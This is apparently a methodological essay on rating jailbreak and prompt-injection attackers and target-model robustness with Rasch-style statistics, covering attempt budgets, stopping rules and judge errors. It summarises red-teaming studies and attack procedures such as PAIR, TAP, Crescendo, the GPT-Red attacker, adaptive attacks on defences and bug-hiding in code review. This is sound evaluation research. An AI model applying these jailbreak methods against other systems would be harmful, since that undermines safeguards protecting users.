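Suppose a contest entrant pastes in a published attack template and changes only the goal. If the template works, the entrant gets a high θ. That rating correctly summarizes the contest and is a reasonable prediction of the entrant's next attempt, but anyone else with the template would have earned the same rating, and the entrant will lose the advantage once developers patch their models against it. Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched against the widely circulated versions.

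*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that fixed templates now rarely work against some target models. Simple disguises and stock framings succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, or 0.17%. An attacking language model using TAP, a procedure that tries several rewordings at once and drops the unpromising ones, succeeded on 8.5% of goals. If the organiser records which template each attempt used, the analyst can give the template its own term in the equation. The skill rating θ of an attacker who copies a template then measures only what that attacker added, which may be nothing.

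A program trained against one target model is harder to rate. For example, a program might have a general skill of 0 but get a bonus of 2 against A, the model it trained on. It succeeds 50% of the time against A and 27% of the time against B. If it makes equal numbers of attempts on both, and other attackers have already provided good estimates of the models' robustness, its fitted skill is 1, the same as an expert's. With that rating, the equation predicts 27% against A and 50% against B, the reverse of the actual rates. Against a new target model with a robustness of 1.5, it predicts 38%, but the program would succeed only 18% of the time.

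Wallace and colleagues found that when they trained only the attacker and left the defenders fixed, it improved mainly against the defender it trained on and did worse against others. The total number of successes doesn't reveal this specialization, because the rating is fitted so that the predicted and actual totals match. An analyst has to compare predicted and actual successes separately for each target model or, better still, rate the attacker only on target models it never trained on.

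An expert who tries only the hardest goals can be underrated. An expert with a skill of 1 breaks A 4.7% of the time on goals of difficulty 2, the same rate as a novice with a skill of −1 on goals of average difficulty. Including goal difficulty δ in the fit can correct this, but only if other attackers tried the same goals or the expert also tried some easier ones. Otherwise the data don't identify the expert's skill. A random-effects fit would still produce a rating, but it would rest largely on the assumption that the expert resembles the other attackers. A contest organiser can avoid this problem by asking every entrant to attempt the same few goals first.

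### Predicting success from test scores

Joint estimation assigns ratings but doesn't explain them. The main attempt to explain them is *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that success depends on the general capability of both the attacker and the target model. Both were language models in the experiments, so the researchers could measure them with the same test, MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law.

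The researchers used 22 openly available models as attackers. Safety-trained models often refuse to help with red teaming, which would make a capable model look like a poor attacker, so the researchers removed the refusals by further training the models on about 1,500 harmful examples. This training changed the attackers' MMLU-Pro scores by at most four percentage points. The researchers tested the attackers against 29 target models, including closed ones such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total of more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

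Each attacker pursued the first 50 goals in HarmBench using up to four procedures:

- PAIR, which revises a request in response to refusals;
- TAP, which explores several revisions at once;
- PAP, which uses techniques of persuasion;
- Crescendo, which works towards the goal over several turns of conversation.

The attacker had up to 25 tries at each goal, and one success was enough to count the goal as achieved. For each pair, the researchers kept the attack success rate (ASR) of the best procedure. These are therefore best-case figures, much higher than the success rate per try.

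An attacker's average attack success rate (ASR) rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. The highest ASR any attacker achieved against a target model fell as the target's MMLU-Pro score rose. The decline was gradual up to a target score of about 0.62, which was the strongest attacker's score, and steep above it.

Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a line for each target model:

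ln(ASR/(1 − ASR)) = *k* · *g* + *b*

Here *g* is the capability gap, the log-odds of the attacker's test score minus the log-odds of the target model's:

*g* = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − ln(*t*/(1 − *t*))

where *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target model's. The median line had a slope *k* of 1.73 and an intercept *b* of −0.79. It has the same form as θ − β, with θ equal to *k* times the log-odds of *a*, and β equal to *k* times the log-odds of *t*, minus *b*. The difference is that test scores take the place of fitted ratings. An attacker who does better than its test score predicts counts as an error in this equation, whereas a joint fit would give it a higher θ.

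To forecast how well people will do, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red-teamer would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. Against an equally capable target model, the gap is 0 and the predicted log-odds are −0.79, or an ASR of 31%. Against a target model that scores 0.95, the gap is 2.18 − 2.94 = −0.77 after rounding. The predicted log-odds are then 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 = −2.12, or 11%. The same calculation for other target models gives:

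| Target model's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR for an attacker at 0.898 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 11% |
| 0.98 | 2% |

No people took part in the experiments, and no attacker scored above 0.62. The assumed human score is 1.7 higher than that in log-odds, so the forecast depends on the claim that only the gap matters, at any level. Small differences in score also count for more near the test's ceiling. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 counts for as much as going from 0.50 to 0.68, so a few mistakes in the answer key could matter as much as a real difference in ability.

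Four target models (the three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B) were far more robust than their scores predicted, and the median line leaves them out. Llama 2 was known for refusing even harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend again. These exceptions show that a developer can make a fairly weak model hard to break. A joint fit would not need to leave them out, because it would give them a high β.

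Attack success correlated more strongly with the attackers' scores in psychology, health and philosophy than with their scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion and psychological insight. That is plausible, but the differences between subjects are fairly weak evidence for it. A model that does well in one subject tends to do well in all of them, so every correlation was high, and there were only 22 attackers from a few model families.

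Attack success also depended on the attack procedure. TAP had the highest ASR overall, but Crescendo and PAP did better on some of the more robust target models. An automated attacker's skill rating therefore measures its language model and procedure together, and changing either one calls for a new rating.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the attacker the same and changed the model that scored its drafts. This barely affected whether any of the 25 tries succeeded, but a better scorer was more likely to pick a working attack as its first choice. Writing attacks and recognising good ones are separate abilities, and both help entrants in a contest where only the attacks they choose to submit are judged.

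### How the forecast has held up

The attackers in this study came from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families, and even its strongest target models are now several generations old. The values of *k* and *b* may well be different today. Later results can be used to check the broader forecast that an attacker of fixed ability will become less effective as target models become more capable.

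Expert red-teamers need longer to jailbreak models than they used to. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the expert effort needed between two models released six months apart, though only for certain kinds of request. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering investment in safeguards. Capability doesn't seem to be the main reason, since Davies reports that benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097).

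Guo and colleagues' crowdworker experiment supports this explanation. Workers broke GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of tasks, but on only 11.7% after the model had extra training in resisting conflicting instructions, even though they averaged more attempts per task against the trained version. On the median line from Panfilov and colleagues, a target model's MMLU-Pro score would have to rise from about 0.80 to 0.90 for capability alone to produce the same drop, which is 1.45 in log-odds.

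Human experts also continue to break very capable models when they have enough time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes another universal jailbreak, which got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks after FAR.AI's 1,500 prepared combinations had all failed. These cases show that people can still succeed as attackers, but not whether they are as effective as before, because neither case comes with a success rate.

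Franco provides a test with automated attackers, two of the procedures from the 2025 study and 7,826 goals. The results don't follow the order of release:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the easiest to break, but Franco attacked it with a newer version of the open-weight model Qwen than the one used on the other two. A stronger attacker may therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The log-odds of success rose by 0.6 with TAP and by 3.0 with PAP between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, while a general increase in the attacker's skill should have raised both by a similar amount. Franco says that running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the difference comes from the change of attacker.

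The other half of the forecast was that more capable models would make more dangerous attackers. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used four reasoning models to attack nine target models and reported an overall success rate of 97.14% on 70 harmful requests. That figure equals 68 out of 70, so it may be the share of requests that succeeded for at least one pair of attacker and target, which would be much easier than succeeding in 97% of all attempts. Either way, capable models can attack well with only a system prompt.

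Some small attacker models are exceptions. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later additions, cites work in which trained attackers with only a billion parameters jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues anticipated this problem. Their equation uses general capability as a stand-in for attacking ability, so it doesn't capture gains from training a model specifically to attack.

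### GPT-Red against people and GPT-5.5

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the clearest example of such an improvement. Wallace and colleagues trained it from GPT-5.5's weights, with roughly as much compute as OpenAI uses for a production model's reinforcement learning. They mixed in ordinary training tasks to preserve its other abilities. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 should therefore have similar general capability, and an equation based on test scores would predict similar attack success for both.

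Wallace and colleagues reported in OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of the replicated scenarios from the prompt injection competition, while people succeeded on 13%. The gap is 3.6 in log-odds, larger than the 2.9 between the most and least robust target models in the original competition.

The 3.6 difference compares GPT-Red and its tools with a particular group of people and their tools, so it does not measure talent alone. GPT-Red could write code to generate variations of an attack and systematically refine its drafts using its harness, software for trying them on the target model. The human figure combines entrants who varied widely in ability and commitment.

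Comparing GPT-Red with frozen GPT-5.5 in the same harness removes much of this difficulty. OpenAI gave both attackers ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent running GPT-5.4 mini, with three runs each. Neither had trained on these tasks. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red succeeded at harder ones. If OpenAI had used only the easy tasks, or stopped early, the two would have received about the same rating.

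OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the replicated competition, GPT-Red's ASR against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in a message rather than in outside content. These rates were low because the target had been trained against this particular attacker, not because GPT-Red had become worse at attacking. This is the reverse of the case in which the attacking program trained on A. If GPT-Red supplied most of the attempts in a joint fit, the fit would probably overstate how well GPT-5.6 resists other attackers.

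Wallace and colleagues also replayed the human attacks from the competition against GPT-5.6. All of them failed. One seemed to succeed, but only because of a grading error. This is encouraging because people wrote the attacks, but they wrote them for older target models and could not revise them when they failed against GPT-5.6.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks that adapt to each defence. They used gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red teaming. The original evaluations had reported ASRs near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

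For example, the defence MetaSecAlign had a reported ASR of 2% on a standard set of fixed attacks, and the automated search raised this to 96%. The ASR for two defences based on careful prompting rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. These increases are about 7 in log-odds, so the choice between fixed and adaptive attacks can affect ASR far more than the choice between target models. Part of the increase comes from the search making many tries instead of the single try a fixed attack makes.

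In the fit, a fixed set of old attacks is a weak attacker whose θ keeps falling as developers learn to block it. If a target model survives the set, we learn only that the model's robustness exceeds the set's skill. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the method that seemed most likely to break it, and they warn that their figures don't rank the defences. A joint fit could rank them only if researchers tested the same methods against several defences.

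They also ran a human contest with more than 500 participants. The participants collectively succeeded on every scenario in a subset, and the automated search succeeded on 69% of them. This is compatible with GPT-Red's large advantage over people nine months later, because the attacking program had changed and the two human results measure different things. A collective success needs only one of several hundred people to find a way in, while the 13% in OpenAI's comparison is a rate for human attacks in general.

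### When only the strongest attacker matters

Many security researchers would object to rating attackers at all. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. A successful attacker can share or sell the method, so it's not very reassuring that the average person would have failed. Panfilov and colleagues use the highest attack success rate against each target model for much the same reason.

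This is a strong objection to reporting only a target model's success rate against an average attacker. It's a weaker objection to joint estimation, because a fitted curve can predict success at any stated level of skill:

| Attacker's skill | ASR of A (β = 2) | ASR of B (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 88% |
| 5 | 95% | 98% |

A developer worried about very strong attackers can conclude from the bottom row that neither target model is safe on its own. If the concern is casual misuse, the top row shows that choosing model A nearly halves the ASR.

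Evaluators who care only about the worst case still need to know how strong their attackers were. Suppose attackers' skills follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of seven attackers would have a skill of about 1.4 on average, and the best of 500 about 3.0. The first would succeed against A about 35% of the time, and the second about 73%. Two evaluations that both report results for "the strongest attacker" can therefore describe very different threats because one recruited more people.

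*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) accepts the attacker's best case as a valid threat model but points out that other versions of the same attack expose further weaknesses. A developer who defends against only the most successful version may leave those weaknesses unfixed.

The main difficulty is that the strongest attackers are usually missing from the data. Suppose only novices, with a skill of −1, have attacked a target model, and they succeed 4.7% of the time. A robustness of 2 with a discrimination of 1 fits this result exactly, as does a robustness of 5 with a discrimination of 0.5. For an attacker with a skill of 3, the first pair of values predicts a success rate of 73% and the second predicts 27%. Adding experts with a skill of 1 would help to choose between them, but predicting the success rate at a skill of 3 would still require assuming that the curve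 keeps its shape. A stronger attacker may discover a new kind of attack, as GPT-Red did during training, and the novices' and experts' results could not be used to predict how well it would work.

If the target models haven't trained against them, strong programs such as GPT-Red can extend the range of attacker skill in the data, and a frozen copy can serve as an anchor between evaluations. An evaluator should publish the skill of the strongest attacker that each target model faced and mark any prediction about stronger attackers as extrapolation.

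## Attempts, effort and judge errors

The expression θ − β − δ gives the log-odds that a single attempt succeeds. Many studies record only whether any of several attempts at a goal succeeded. An attacker who makes more attempts then looks more skilled, and a target model that attackers gave up on early looks more robust than it is.

### Best of K attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

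1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work through the case of *p* = 0.01:

| Attempts (*K*) | Chance of at least one success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −4.6 |
| 90 | about 60% | 0.4 |
| 400 | about 98% | 4.0 |

An analyst who treated each row as the result of one attempt would rate an attacker with 400 tries 8.6 higher than an attacker with one, even though every attempt had the same chance of success. The gap between GPT-Red and human entrants was only 3.6.

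If the organiser logged every attempt, the analyst can fit the attempts one by one. If only the result for each goal survives, the likelihood should use 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, with *p* taken from the equation. There is also a scale on which the number of attempts simply adds. If *P* is the chance of at least one success, then 1 − *P* = (1 − *p*)^*K*, and taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln(1 − *P*)) = ln(−ln(1 − *p*)) + ln *K*

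so *K* enters as a known constant.

These formulas require the chance of success on each goal, not just the average over goals. If every goal has a 1% chance per attempt, 400 attempts at each goal will achieve about 98% of the goals. If half the goals have a 2% chance and the rest are impossible, the average is still 1%, but 400 attempts at each will achieve only 50%. Two target models with the same ASR per attempt can therefore have very different best-of-400 ASRs.

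Chouldechova and colleagues saw this kind of shift in two Llama 2 chat models when they varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily with temperature, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

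### Resampling as a baseline

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often an attacker with no technique succeeds through repetition alone. They took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest target models in that comparison. They sampled 50 answers to each request at a temperature of 2.0, and the judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests.

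In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% on this target model, and most of the others scored below 60%. Each jailbreak had about 50 tries per request, while the unaltered requests, which scored 31%, had only one. Much of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage over no jailbreak may therefore come from the extra tries, and most of the 17 methods may be no better than repeating the unaltered request.

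The 83% figure calls for caution because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, many of the requests were fairly harmless, and very high temperatures produce garbled text that can fool a judge. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so the figure doesn't carry over to current target models. But Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 7B for each of 50 harmful requests. Their strictest judge counted no successes when each request had a single answer, but counted successes on half the requests when each had 100. An informal check by hand lowered the second figure to about 42%.

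Some published rankings of attacks compare even more unequal numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a result in which Generation Exploitation scored 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat and GCG scored 31%. Generation Exploitation had picked the best of 392 answers to each request, while GCG had produced one answer after 500 steps of optimisation. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed 98% of the time with 392 answers.

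Changing the budget can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the model Vicuna, one that repeatedly rewrites the request and one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. When rewriting could draw up to 25 answers and the story only one, rewriting had a success rate of 64% and the story 32%. When each could draw up to five, the story had a success rate of 66% and rewriting 16%. The second comparison also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the number of answers doesn't account for the whole change.

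Trying several versions of an attack is another way of adding attempts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* reports that three templates for the PAIR procedure achieved 53%, 55% and 69% of the goals against Mistral-7B, and that 88% of the goals were achieved by at least one template. The combined figure would have been 93% if the templates had succeeded independently, but they tended to succeed on the same goals.

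A ranking of attack methods is good evidence of skill only if every method, including a baseline that just repeats the request, had the same number of tries.

### Stopping after a success

In most of these experiments the researchers set a limit on attempts in advance. People usually decide for themselves when to stop. They tend to move on after a success and keep trying after a failure, so the number of attempts depends on the results.

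In the crowdworker test by Guo and colleagues, each of the 127 workers attacked up to ten combinations of a system and a type of task. The systems were GPT-5-Mini, a hardened version with extra training, and a hardened version with a monitor, which was a second copy of the model that checked each answer. Guo and colleagues split each bounty among the successful workers, partly to discourage them from sharing attacks. Sharing would have made individual workers look more skilled than they were.

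| | GPT-5-Mini | Hardened | Hardened, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attacked | 271 | 265 | 268 |
| Average attempts per task | 32.8 | 52.4 | 43.1 |
| Share of tasks broken | 36.2% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Success rate per attempt, as reported | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Tasks broken divided by attempts | 1.1% | 0.22% | 0.16% |

The share of tasks on which workers broke the model was 3.1 times as high for GPT-5-Mini as for the hardened version. The reported success rate per attempt was about 3.8 times as high, or between 3.2 and 4.4 times given the rounding. The share of tasks understates the improvement because workers made 60% more attempts per task on the hardened version, which gave them more chances to break it. That share also has a ceiling, because a task counts only once even if a worker could have broken it many times.

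The last row of the table gives an even larger ratio, 4.9. Guo and colleagues don't explain why their reported rates are higher than the number of tasks broken divided by the number of attempts. They may have calculated a rate for each task and then averaged the rates. This would overstate the chance of success, because a task broken by luck on the first try counts as 100%. An attacker who has a constant 1% chance of success per attempt and always stops at the first success would average 4.7% on this measure.

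The paper gives no stopping rule, but a worker earned nothing extra for breaking the same combination twice, so most workers presumably stopped after one success. If they all did, and if on a given system every attempt had the same chance of success and everyone who failed gave up after the same number of attempts, the figures imply that this number was about 41 on GPT-5-Mini and about 56 on the hardened version. If unsuccessful workers had given up after 41 attempts on both, the hardened version would have received about 39 attempts per task instead of 52, and workers would have broken 8.7% of the tasks instead of 11.7%. On these assumptions, about two thirds of the additional attempts came from workers persisting longer, and the rest came from fewer workers succeeding early and stopping.

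Workers didn't always persist longer against harder systems, though. They made fewer attempts per task against the version with the monitor than against the hardened version alone. An analyst correcting for effort therefore needs the record of attempts and can't assume that effort rises with robustness.

### Modelling the first success

The standard remedy comes from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. The analyst models *h*ₖ, the chance that attempt *k* succeeds given that the first *k* − 1 attempts failed. With the terms for skill, robustness and goal difficulty, this becomes

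ln(*h*ₖ/(1 − *h*ₖ)) = θ − β − δ + γₖ

where γₖ lets the chance rise or fall as the attempts go on, and γ₁ is 0. An attacker who succeeds on the third attempt contributes (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)*h*₃ to the likelihood. One who gives up after 20 failures contributes the product of the 20 terms 1 − *h*ₖ. Statisticians call the second record censored, because it establishes only that the first success would have come later than attempt 20.

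In practice, this is the usual joint fit with one row for each attempt, up to and including the first success. An attacker makes attempt *k* only if the earlier ones failed, but this needs no correction because *h*ₖ is already conditional on those failures. If the chance of success is the same on every attempt, the estimate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, as in the last row of the table.

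*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for automated attacks on AI agents. The attack program tried up to ten plans for each harmful request and stopped at the first success. The researchers then estimated how the attack's language changed the chance that the next plan would work, using a statistical model that gives each harmful intent its own baseline. For the target model Qwen3-Next, the chance with Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the chance with English.

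They also propose a summary that gives early successes more weight by adding up the share of requests broken after one plan, after two, and so on up to ten. If two target models both end with 40% of requests broken, the sum is 4.0 for a model whose breaks all came on the first plan and 0.4 for one whose breaks all came on the tenth.

The γₖ term matters because the chance of success is often far from constant. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, and that the yield had dropped sharply by the third. Later revisions may have been worse, or TAP may have achieved the easy goals first, leaving the hard ones for later steps. Goal difficulty terms can help separate these explanations if several attackers pursued each goal.

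This approach fails if attackers give up for reasons that predict their chances of success. Suppose they quit when they see no progress and continue when the target model seems close to complying. The later attempts then come mainly from promising cases, so the fit overestimates how well the attackers who quit would have done. An organiser can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of attempts on every task.

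### Refused and invalid attacks

Sometimes an attacker never produces a usable attack. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had AI models hide exploitable bugs in maintenance work on 14 open-source software libraries. Other AI models, the targets, reviewed the code and tried to repair it. An attack succeeded if its exploit still worked afterward.

Each attacker had 70 opportunities, or slots, in each of three set-ups. Some attackers refused to take part, and some of the attacks they did submit were invalid because the exploit didn't work even before the review. Yang and colleagues divide successes by slots, so refusals and invalid attacks count as failures. Dividing by valid attacks or by launches, which include retries after a refusal, gives quite different results. These are the totals for two attackers when GPT-6-Sol was the reviewer:

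| | Claude Sonnet 5 attacking | GPT-6-Sol attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 16 | 17 |
| Share of 210 slots | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| Share of valid attacks | 13.8% (of 116) | 9.6% (of 177) |
| Share of launches | 2.0% (of 785) | 6.5% (of 262) |

GPT-6-Sol is slightly ahead per slot, Sonnet 5 is ahead per valid attack, and GPT-6-Sol is far ahead per launch. The per-slot and per-valid-attack gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The per-launch gap is mostly due to Sonnet 5's refusals, which made up 499 of its 785 launches.

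Dividing by valid attacks also changes the mix of goals. Sonnet 5 produced few valid attacks in the two set-ups where the reviewer saw a single code change and attacks rarely survived. A larger share of its valid attacks therefore came from the set-up where the reviewer had to check a long history of changes and attacks survived more often. In that set-up alone, the success rates were 25.9% for Sonnet 5 and 22.9% for GPT-6-Sol.

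The denominator should include Sonnet 5's refusals when the question is what people could do with the model as released, but not when the question is how skilled it is, because a refusal provides no information about how well the reviewer resists attacks. An analyst can address both questions by fitting two equations, one for the chance that an attacker produces a valid attack and another, with θ and β, for the chance that a valid attack succeeds.

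### How judge errors change the rate

The judge in CyberDual is a program that reruns the exploit, so there is little room for disagreement. Most red-team judges have to interpret a reply instead. Chouldechova and colleagues give the ASR that a fallible judge will report on average:

ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

- α is the true success rate, the share of attempts that really meet the success criterion.
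- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge counts as successes.

In their example, two equally vulnerable systems get different scores from a judge that is 80% accurate on both. They state the true rate, the accuracy and the two ASRs, which together fix the error rates:

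| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more successes on the first system and marks more failures as successes on the second. The reported rates differ by 0.57 in log-odds, which a joint fit would treat as a difference in robustness. An analyst who knows the error rates can recover the true rate as α = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), which gives 50% for both systems.

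False positives especially distort the reported ASRs of robust target models. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% on two target models with true success rates of 0.1% and 1%. Their reported ASRs would be about 1.1% and 1.9%. The true gap is 2.3 in log-odds, but the reported gap is less than 0.6, even though the judge has the same error rates on both models.

The analyst can include these errors in a joint fit by setting the chance of a reported success to FPR + (TPR − FPR) · *p*, where *p* is the chance of a true success from the equation. IRT uses a similar floor for multiple-choice tests because a student who knows nothing can still guess correctly.

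False positives also accumulate over attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly credit an attacker with 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts at each, if its errors were independent. In a first-success model, a false positive also ends the record of attempts at that goal early.

### How much judges disagree

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, used Garak, a popular program that attacks language models automatically, to collect about 23,000 replies from three target models. Two judges scored each reply: Garak's default, which mostly looks for particular words and patterns, and the language model Grok 4.1. The judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those.

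They then used GPT-5.2 as a third judge to check the other two, after finding that it agreed with a human on 93% of 200 replies. In the 22 categories with substantial disagreement, Grok 4.1 matched GPT-5.2 on 89% of replies and the default judge on 72%, though the default judge did better in four categories. Changing the judge could move the reported ASR by up to 33 percentage points in either direction.

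The disagreement can be much larger for a particular attack. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that checked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes, while a Qwen3 model with a written scoring guide counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English, which contained no refusal but didn't help the attacker.

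### Adding a severity term for each judge

Educational testing has a similar problem when several examiners mark essays. John Linacre's many-facet Rasch model, published in 1989, gives each examiner a severity. For red teaming the equation becomes

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = θ − β − δ − σ

where σ is the judge's severity and *p* is now the chance that the judge counts the attempt as a success. If an expert has a 50% success rate against target model B with an average judge, a judge with a severity of 1 would report 27%. For judges who give graded scores, the model adds a threshold for each step up the scale.

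AI judges can differ greatly in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 of them score the same essays, and their severities spanned 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On another set of essays, the spread was 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

The data must be connected across judges too. If each target model has its own judge, raising a target model's robustness and lowering its judge's severity by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. Having several judges score the same saved replies provides this connection with little extra work. The fit should then include a term for each reply, because two judges' scores of the same reply don't count as two independent attempts.

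The main weakness is the assumption that a judge is equally severe towards every target model. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, HarmBench's classifier put Llama-3 below Llama-2 by 0.87 in log-odds, while OpenAI's moderation tool put it above by 0.83. If each judge were equally severe towards both models, the two judges should have found about the same difference. A judge's severity can also vary by attack method. Nguyen and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier was far more lenient than their Qwen3 judge on translated requests (62.7% against 2.7%) but far stricter on the science-fiction attack (0% against 37.3%).

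Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested this assumption for nine language models that rated hateful comments. They added a term for each pairing of rater and targeted group, and 82 of the 126 terms were statistically significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than each model's general severity predicted.

A red-team analyst could add a similar term, μ, for each pair of a judge and a target model. This would show when judges disagree about a particular target model, but not which of them is right. Raising the target model's β and lowering every judge's μ for it by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged, so a bias that all the judges share can't be distinguished from robustness. In the example with scores of 46% and 60%, adding a second judge with the same error rates would only make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

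The analyst therefore needs some carefully human-labelled replies from each target model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model and attack method. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) simply left one attack out of the results after its developers identified a limitation in the judge.

For robust target models, checking the reported successes takes fairly little work. Claude Opus 4.5's ASR of 0.5% in the prompt injection competition corresponds to only about 60 successes, so a person could read all of them and remove the false positives. Finding the successes that the judge missed is harder because they are scattered among almost 12,000 reported failures. If the judge missed 20 successes, a random sample of 500 reported failures would contain fewer than one of them on average.

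## Whether robustness is one quantity

Every equation so far gives a target model a single robustness value β. Under the basic equation, all attackers should therefore rank the target models in the same order, with the same gaps in log-odds between them, apart from chance. Under the two-parameter model, the order can change with skill, but two attackers of equal skill should still get the same order and gaps.

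### Two attackers who disagree

Suppose that one attacker writes persuasive stories and another hides instructions in code. Each makes 1,000 attempts on each target model:

| | Against A | Against B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 (stories) | 50% | 12% | 31% |
| Attacker 2 (code) | 12% | 50% | 31% |
| Overall | 31% | 31% | 31% |

A single-scale fit matches only the totals for each attacker and each target model, and these are all equal. It therefore rates the two attackers as equally skilled and the two target models as equally robust, and predicts a 31% success rate for all four pairs. Each prediction is wrong by 19 percentage points. Yet the estimated gap between A and B is 0 with a standard error of about 0.07, which looks precise and would look more so with more attempts.

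The rating also depends on which attackers take part. If a third attacker joins who works exactly like attacker 1, the success rates become 37% against A and 25% against B, and B's estimated robustness is 0.6 higher than A's. If the third attacker works exactly like attacker 2 instead, A's is higher by the same amount. Joint estimation removes the effect of the attacker mix when attackers differ only in general skill, but differences in speciality can still distort the comparison.

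### Cyclic strengths

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, studied the same problem in games. Rock, paper and scissors each beat one opponent and lose to the other, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every match. The outcome of every match is actually certain, so the ratings have no predictive value.

They proved exactly when Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win probabilities. For any three players *i*, *j* and *k*, the log-odds around the cycle have to cancel:

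ln(*p*ᵢⱼ/*p*ⱼᵢ) + ln(*p*ⱼₖ/*p*ₖⱼ) + ln(*p*ₖᵢ/*p*ᵢₖ) = 0

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that *i* beats *j*. If each player beats the next one 90% of the time, the sum is 3 × 2.2 = 6.6, and no set of ratings fits.

Attackers never compete against each other, so the shortest cycle in red-team data has two attackers and two target models. If robustness is one quantity, the log-odds gap between A and B is the same for both attackers. In the example, the log-odds are 0 at 50% and −2 at 12%, so the gap is 2 for attacker 1 and −2 for attacker 2, a difference of 4.

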